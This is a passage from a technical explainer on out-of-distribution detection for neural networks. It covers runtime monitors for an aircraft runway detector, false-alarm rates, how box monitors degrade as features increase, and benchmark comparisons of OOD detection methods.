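| OOD inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

The monitors caught largely different errors, so together they rejected nearly half of them. But they also rejected 39% of the images on which the detector was right. Rejecting images at random would give 20% in the last column, and the first two monitors did only slightly better. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 18.1% for the box monitor alone, which made about a quarter as many rejections. The operating-conditions check, though, is meant to keep the aircraft within its specification, and it does that even when it rejects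 a correct result.

Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. The position and attitude readings were unchanged, so the operating-conditions check could not detect the degradation. The OOD check caught every error on images with mild noise, but only because it rejected 99.8% of those images, including nearly all of the 68% on which the detector had been right. On images with medium frosted blur, it caught only about one error in six.

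The box monitor did badly on degraded images. Under heavy noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught about 6% of those failures. One likely reason is that the monitor checks only the runways the detector reports. If the detector finds no runway, the monitor has no values to compare with the boxes.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three checks complement each other but leave the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

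### What happens after a rejection

In some systems, a rejection hands control to a backup. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes this arrangement as runtime assurance, where a trusted monitor checks a complex function that engineers can't fully trust. The paper notes that many OOD monitors use machine learning themselves, so they need assurance too. It adds that limits on operating conditions avoid this problem, but they depend on engineers being able to define those conditions completely, which is hard for a system that interprets images.

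A landing aircraft could fall back on its other instruments, or abandon the approach and climb away. At 140 knots, it has more than a minute left at 3 nautical miles out but about two seconds at 0.08 nautical miles, so a late rejection is much more disruptive than an early one. The three landing monitors together rejected 41% of images. A backup that runs that often is effectively a second main system and must be able to handle that much use.

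Other systems can refer an input to a person when there is time for a response. With the lung images that Singh's rules classified, a radiologist can look at the scan before anyone acts on it, but nobody could respond in time for a line of braking vehicles.

The system can also accept the input and log the alarm. This suits batch methods, which raise an alarm only after the system has acted on hundreds of unfamiliar inputs. The log can still show that the model needs retraining or should be withdrawn. Developers can also enlarge a box to include inputs that raised false alarms, once someone has confirmed that each input is a genuine member.

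### Base rates and the false-alarm budget

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

In general, if a share *p* of inputs are OOD, the monitor catches a share *r* of them, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

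*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If OOD inputs are ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the share falls below 2%. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. FPR95, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, as in this example, doesn't reflect it either.

The box monitor's alarms looked more reliable in the landing test than they would with a better detector. The monitor rejected 20% of the detector's errors and 8% of its correct results, and 38% of the rejected results were errors. If the detector were wrong on only 1% of images and the monitor's rejection rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 2%.

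A developer can avoid too many false alarms by starting from the number that operators can handle. If a system checks 10,000 inputs a day and its staff have time for 20 false alarms, the acceptable false-alarm rate is 0.2%. For a box with four features and limits like those of ID3-SD, dividing this rate equally among the features gives an α of 0.05%. If the features are normally distributed, the limits are then about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. For a monitor that counts violations, the developer can choose the count that only 0.2% of held-out clean inputs exceed. This takes a lot of held-out data, since even with 5,000 inputs, only about ten would be above the threshold.

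A stricter limit on false alarms makes each alarm more likely to be genuine but usually lets more OOD inputs through. Suppose that cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% also cuts the share of OOD inputs caught from 90% to 50%. The monitor then raises about 70 alarms a day instead of 585, and 72% of them are genuine, but it misses 50 OOD inputs a day instead of 10. The acceptable number of misses depends on how much harm a missed input can do. If the monitor misses too many, the developer needs more informative features or a backup that can handle more false alarms.

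## Whether rejection holds as the number of features grows

A monitor that misses too many OOD inputs can be improved by checking more features, because an input that looks ordinary on two measurements may look strange on a third. A coin sorter could measure electrical conductivity as well as diameter and weight, and a neural network already computes thousands of internal values that a monitor could check. But each added feature may also cause the monitor to wrongly reject more genuine members, and it creates new combinations of values that no member has.

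### How false alarms grow

If the limits on each feature exclude a share α of members, and the features are independent, a member passes the checks on all *d* features with probability (1 − α)^*d*. At α = 1%, 99% of members pass with one feature and 37% pass with 100.

For the tightest box, the number of training examples *n* takes the place of α. As with the coins, a new member falls outside the range of one feature with probability 2/(*n* + 1), so it passes that check with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). If the features are independent, it passes all of them with probability

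((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))^*d*.

The table gives the share of members that pass.

| Features | Limits that exclude 1% per feature | Tightest box, 1,000 examples | Tightest box, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 82% |

Ten times as many features require about ten times as many examples. To keep the average false-alarm rate at 5%, the tightest box needs about 39 examples per feature, or 30,000 for a layer of 768 neurons. The PAC formula gave 317,000 for the same layer, partly because it guarantees a rate below 5% for nearly every training set instead of on average.

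A developer without that much data can widen the limits instead. If the features are independent and normally distributed, limits at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean accept 95% of members when there is one feature. To still accept 95%, the limits must be at about 3.5 standard deviations with 100 features and 4.05 with 1,000.

Widening the limits this way can cause many misses. Suppose some non-members average three standard deviations above the members on one feature, with the same spread, and look normal on all the others, so the other features don't help detect them. Limits set for that feature alone catch 85% of these non-members. The share that this feature catches falls to 32% when the developer widens its limits to accommodate 100 features, and to 15% with 1,000.

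### Why a large box is almost empty

Suppose the members of a class fill a ball that touches every face of its box. With two features the ball is a disc, and it fills 79% of the square. For an even number of features *d* = 2*k*, the share is

(π/4)^*k* / *k*!

The factorial in the denominator makes this fraction shrink very quickly, to 0.25% of the box with ten features and 0.000002% with 20. The rest of the box is in and around its corners. With 20 features there are about a million corners, each 4.5 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

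A learned box is smaller than this one, because few members lie near the edge of the ball along any single feature. With 20 features and 1,000 examples spread evenly through the ball, the learned limits reach only about 0.6 of the way from the centre to the edge. More than 99.9% of this smaller box still lies outside the ball.

These percentages show how many kinds of non-member a box could accept. They aren't miss rates, because empty space causes a miss only when a non-member lands in it. Take 100 independent features, each normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from its mean. The squares of a member's values add up to about 100, so its distance from the centre is about 10, and nearly all members lie between 8 and 12. An input 2 standard deviations above the mean on every feature is at distance 20, and an input exactly average on every feature is at distance 0. A box with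 limits at 2.576 standard deviations accepts both, although both are far from nearly all members.

The average input is the harder of the two inputs to catch by adding up scores. HBOS and ECOD score each feature by how rare its value is, so they would give the average input the lowest possible anomaly score. Lower and upper limits on the distance itself would exclude both inputs, so a range can still work if someone finds the right quantity to measure. Smoother one-class methods can have similar trouble. Kardan and Stanley (2016) write in *Fitted Learning* that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, for a one-class support vector machine to learn a region with a hollow inside.

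Replacing the box with the convex hull of the training examples removes the corners, but fails for the opposite reason. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 values that a pretrained image network computes in one layer, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

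| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

At 30 features, a rejecter that used the hull of the 50,000 training images would have rejected almost every genuine CIFAR image. By the union bound, the tightest box around the same training images would accept about 99.9% of new images from the same source. The box has a low false-alarm rate because it includes empty space that the hull leaves out.

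Adding examples improves the hull's coverage very slowly. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, the hull captures new points only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. For 100 features that is about 11 trillion examples, while the tightest box needs about 3,900 to accept 95% of members. In their simulations, the hull still needs exponentially many examples when the data vary in only one way, as points along a curve do, if the curve bends through many dimensions.

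Genuine images therefore normally lie outside the hull, but their distance from it may still help distinguish them from out-of-distribution inputs. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels lie to theirs. This favours scoring inputs by their distance from the hull over rejecting every input outside it.

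Someone can also deliberately build inputs that stay within the limits. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this weakness in their detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*.

### What dependence between features changes

Real features are rarely independent, and this reduces false alarms. If all 100 features were copies of one feature, 99% of members would pass at α = 1%, compared with 37% if the features were independent.

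When features depend on one another, they also leave more of the box empty. If all the features were copies of one another, the members would lie on the diagonal of the box, which has no volume. The limits on each feature would not change, because they depend only on that feature's values.

The table shows the effect for 100 normally distributed features with the same correlation between every pair. The last column compares the volume of the ellipsoid that holds a fixed share of the members to its volume when the features are independent.

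| Correlation | Members that pass at α = 1% | Relative volume of the members' region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | about 1/100,000,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, false alarms fall by about half, but the members' region shrinks by a factor of a hundred trillion while the box stays the same size. The two-neuron box that wrongly accepted an unsupported corner shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

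A developer can remove the correlations with principal component analysis, which replaces the features with uncorrelated weighted sums. If the features are jointly normal, the sums are also independent. Ranges on the sums follow the slant of the data, so they would exclude a pebble that is too dense to be a lime. However, with 100 independent sums, the false-alarm rate returns to its original level, and only 37% of members pass at α = 1%. The developer then has to widen the limits or count violations.

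### Why counting stops improving

Counting violations avoids many false alarms, because the monitor can be set to allow as many violations as genuine inputs usually have. Whether it can also detect OOD inputs depends on how much that number varies among genuine inputs.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 neurons, each out of range for 2% of genuine inputs and 4% of OOD inputs. On average, 20 neurons are out of range for a genuine input and 40 for an OOD input. If the neurons are independent, the count for genuine inputs has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The difference of 20 is then about 4.5 standard deviations, which separates the two groups almost perfectly.

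Now let the violations of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.05. This is a weak link. If one neuron is out of range, the chance that another one is too rises from 2% to about 7%. It could arise because a genuine but very dark photograph pushes many neurons out of range together. For *d* neurons with violation rate *p* and correlation *r*, the variance of the count is

*d* · *p*(1 − *p*) · [1 + (*d* − 1)*r*].

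With *r* = 0.05 and 1,000 neurons, the factor in square brackets is about 51, so the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 31.6 and the same shift of 20 is only 0.6 standard deviations. The AUROC would be about 0.996 for independent neurons, but would drop to about 0.7 under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated counts.

Adding neurons barely helps once the violations are correlated, as these shifts in standard deviations show.

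| Neurons | Independent | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.64 |

If the correlation between violations is 0.05, even an unlimited number of neurons would separate the groups no better than 20 independent ones. This may be one reason detection peaked at 750 neurons per layer in the RangeAD experiments of Hinkamp and colleagues, although they didn't measure this correlation.

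The calculation also assumes that an OOD input affects every neuron. Suppose instead that it affects only 20 of the 1,000, each of which goes out of range half the time. The count then rises by 9.6 on average. If the monitor counted only those 20 neurons and they were independent, this would be a shift of 15 standard deviations. When it counts all 1,000, the other 980 add noise but no information, so the shift is 2.2 standard deviations if the neurons are independent and 0.3 with the weak correlation.

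Watching fewer neurons would therefore help, but the useful ones differ from one kind of OOD input to another, and the developer doesn't know which kinds will turn up. Some methods choose neurons by how they behave on the known classes. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes one that keeps only the neurons whose values, before the activation function, are always positive or always negative for a class, and counts how many of them break their bounds. Hinkamp and colleagues plan to prune neurons in future work.

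### Raw pixels and learned features

The calculations so far treat all features alike, but the choice of features can matter more than their number. A CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. A flat grey square is in the middle of the range for each, so limits on pixel values would accept it as a photograph of anything.

Fu and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10 by treating one class as known and the other nine as OOD, and repeating this for each class. Their detector measures an input's distance from the average known image and its length as a vector, then compares both with the values for the known images. On raw pixels, it had an average AUROC of 0.680. Five other methods, all neural networks, scored between 0.594 and 0.664. On features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, their detector scored 0.962, and its AUROC for cats rose from 0.585 to 0.943.

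This large gain overstates how well learned features detect classes that are new to the network. The detector also received 100 images drawn at random from a mixture of the known and OOD classes, and it subtracted their average from every input. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of animals and vehicles, so it had already learned to tell apart many of the classes that counted as unknown in the test. PANDA, another method that uses pretrained features, averaged 0.925.

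None of these detectors sets a separate range for each feature. Fu and colleagues included ECOD, which scores features one at a time, but only in a speed test, where its time rose from 8 to 2,245 milliseconds as the number of features increased from 10 to 2,000. A cleaner experiment would apply the same per-feature limits to the pixels and to the learned features of the same images. The closest evidence is an indirect comparison on astronomy pictures, where RangeAD's ranges on learned features far outperformed an isolation forest, which also splits on single features and probably used raw pixels.

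However, learned features don't guarantee that ranges will work well. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) introduced a detector that sets ranges on values computed from an image network's channels, each of which responds to one visual pattern across the image. For each pair of channels, the detector multiplies their values across the image and adds up the products, which gives a Gram matrix. It stores the smallest and largest training value of each entry in the matrix, and scores a new image by how far its values fall outside these ranges. The products carry some information about which channels respond together, which a plain box lacks.

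*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) reported that the Gram detector worked well, and suggested that its success came more from adding up the deviations than from the Gram matrix. The paper also tried the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits instead of the smallest and largest values. In more recent benchmarks, the Gram detector scores among the worst of any method. The networks, test images and implementations may all have differed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

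### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

Most of these benchmark scores use the test sets of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K alone. *OODD* (2025) lists the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 as CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of small photographs, and the far-OOD images as handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets contain wildlife, textures and a broad range of other photographs.

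The table gives AUROCs from *RankOOD* (2025) and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Known classes | OOD inputs | Gram ranges | Nearest neighbours | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.587 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.717 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.517 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
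| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.734 | 0.824 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.712 | 0.932 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 0.617 | 0.711 | – |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 0.797 | 0.902 | – |

The Gram ranges are close to chance on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. *BootOOD* (2025) reports similarly poor scores for CIFAR-10, 0.526 on near-OOD and 0.697 on far-OOD. But limits on single features can do much better. The boxes of Yahiaoui and colleagues, which are built around small clusters of images, also check one feature at a time, and they scored 0.907 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

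Agreement between papers is weak evidence when they may be reporting the same results. Three papers give identical nearest-neighbour scores for CIFAR-10, down to the second decimal of the percentage and the margin of error, so the scores almost certainly come from the same runs. Yahiaoui and colleagues say they took their comparison scores from published papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard.

Far-OOD images are usually easier to detect than near-OOD images, by a wide margin on ImageNet. The counting example suggests that this is because they differ from the training images in more features. A handwritten digit differs from a photograph in almost every feature a network measures, whereas an unfamiliar animal may differ from a familiar one in only a few, which the remaining features can outweigh.

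Far-OOD images aren't always easier to detect than near-OOD ones, though. On CIFAR-100, softmax does slightly worse on them. Benchmark designers sort images into near and far by what they show, but images that look unrelated to a person may still produce similar values in a particular network.

*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, divides the OOD inputs more finely, into near, far, extreme and synthetic. Nearest neighbours have AUROCs of 0.843, 0.925, 0.963 and 0.940, respectively. ReAct, which caps unusually large neuron values before the network computes its output, has AUROCs of 0.810, 0.874, 0.820 and 0.813, so it detects extreme inputs less well than far ones.

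ReAct sets an upper limit on neuron values, as a box does, but it lowers values that exceed the limit instead of rejecting the input. It is normally combined with the energy score, a confidence measure computed from all the network's outputs. On ImageNet-1K, the energy score alone has an AUROC of 0.759 on near-OOD images and 0.895 on far-OOD images. Adding ReAct raises these to 0.774 and 0.937, so the limit again helps more with far-OOD images.

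Larger models trained on more varied data are still worse at rejecting inputs that resemble the known data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the method's AUROC is 0.9997 on handwritten digits but 0.842 on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it accepts one digit in 10,000 and 60% of the CIFAR-10 images. With ImageNet as the known data, it accepts 18% of texture images and 61% of NINCO images.

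These results could mean that the descriptions are too loose, or that the features don't separate near-OOD images from members. Experiments with the Mahalanobis distance help test the first explanation, because it accounts for correlations between features and so avoids much of a box's empty space. On CIFAR-100 it scores only 0.587 on near-OOD images, far below softmax. A later version scores 0.802 by subtracting each image's distance to the training data as a whole, which removes variation that has little to do with class. So a tighter shape helps only if it is tight in the directions that distinguish classes.

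*Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) lets the shape vary much more freely. It draws a cone from the centre of each class through each of that class's training vectors, wide enough to include a chosen number of the vector's neighbours. It then limits how far the class extends within each cone, starting from the mean distance plus two standard deviations. The distance from the centre of a class to its boundary can therefore differ by direction.

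With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the largest network tested, the cones have an average AUROC of 0.920 on far-OOD images and 0.799 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.894 and 0.762 for nearest neighbours. However, the cones still accept 76% of near-OOD images when they accept 95% of known ones. These figures may be optimistic, because the published procedure sets the limits using the known-class test images as well as the training images.

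Vapsi and colleagues' smallest network accepted 52% of far-OOD images, and their largest accepted 36%. For near-OOD images, the share fell only from 79% to 76%. They used different far-OOD and near-OOD sets from OpenOOD, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

Other researchers change the features instead of the shape. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) train a network to arrange the known classes near the edge of a curved space according to how they are related. Unfamiliar images should then fall between the classes or near the centre. They report better detection than ordinary training across 13 datasets and 13 scoring methods. A monitor with one range per feature for all classes together would still accept images near the centre, because the centre lies inside every range. Separate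 boxes for each class could exclude the centre.

Training on examples of non-members can help more than either change. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a supplied set of OOD images. In the *RankOOD* comparison, it scores 0.883 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.813 for the best method without such training images. On far-OOD images it scores 0.814, below several methods trained without outliers, probably because its training outliers looked more like the near-OOD images. On ImageNet-200 it has no advantage even on near-OOD images, scoring 0.848 against 0.853 for RankOOD.
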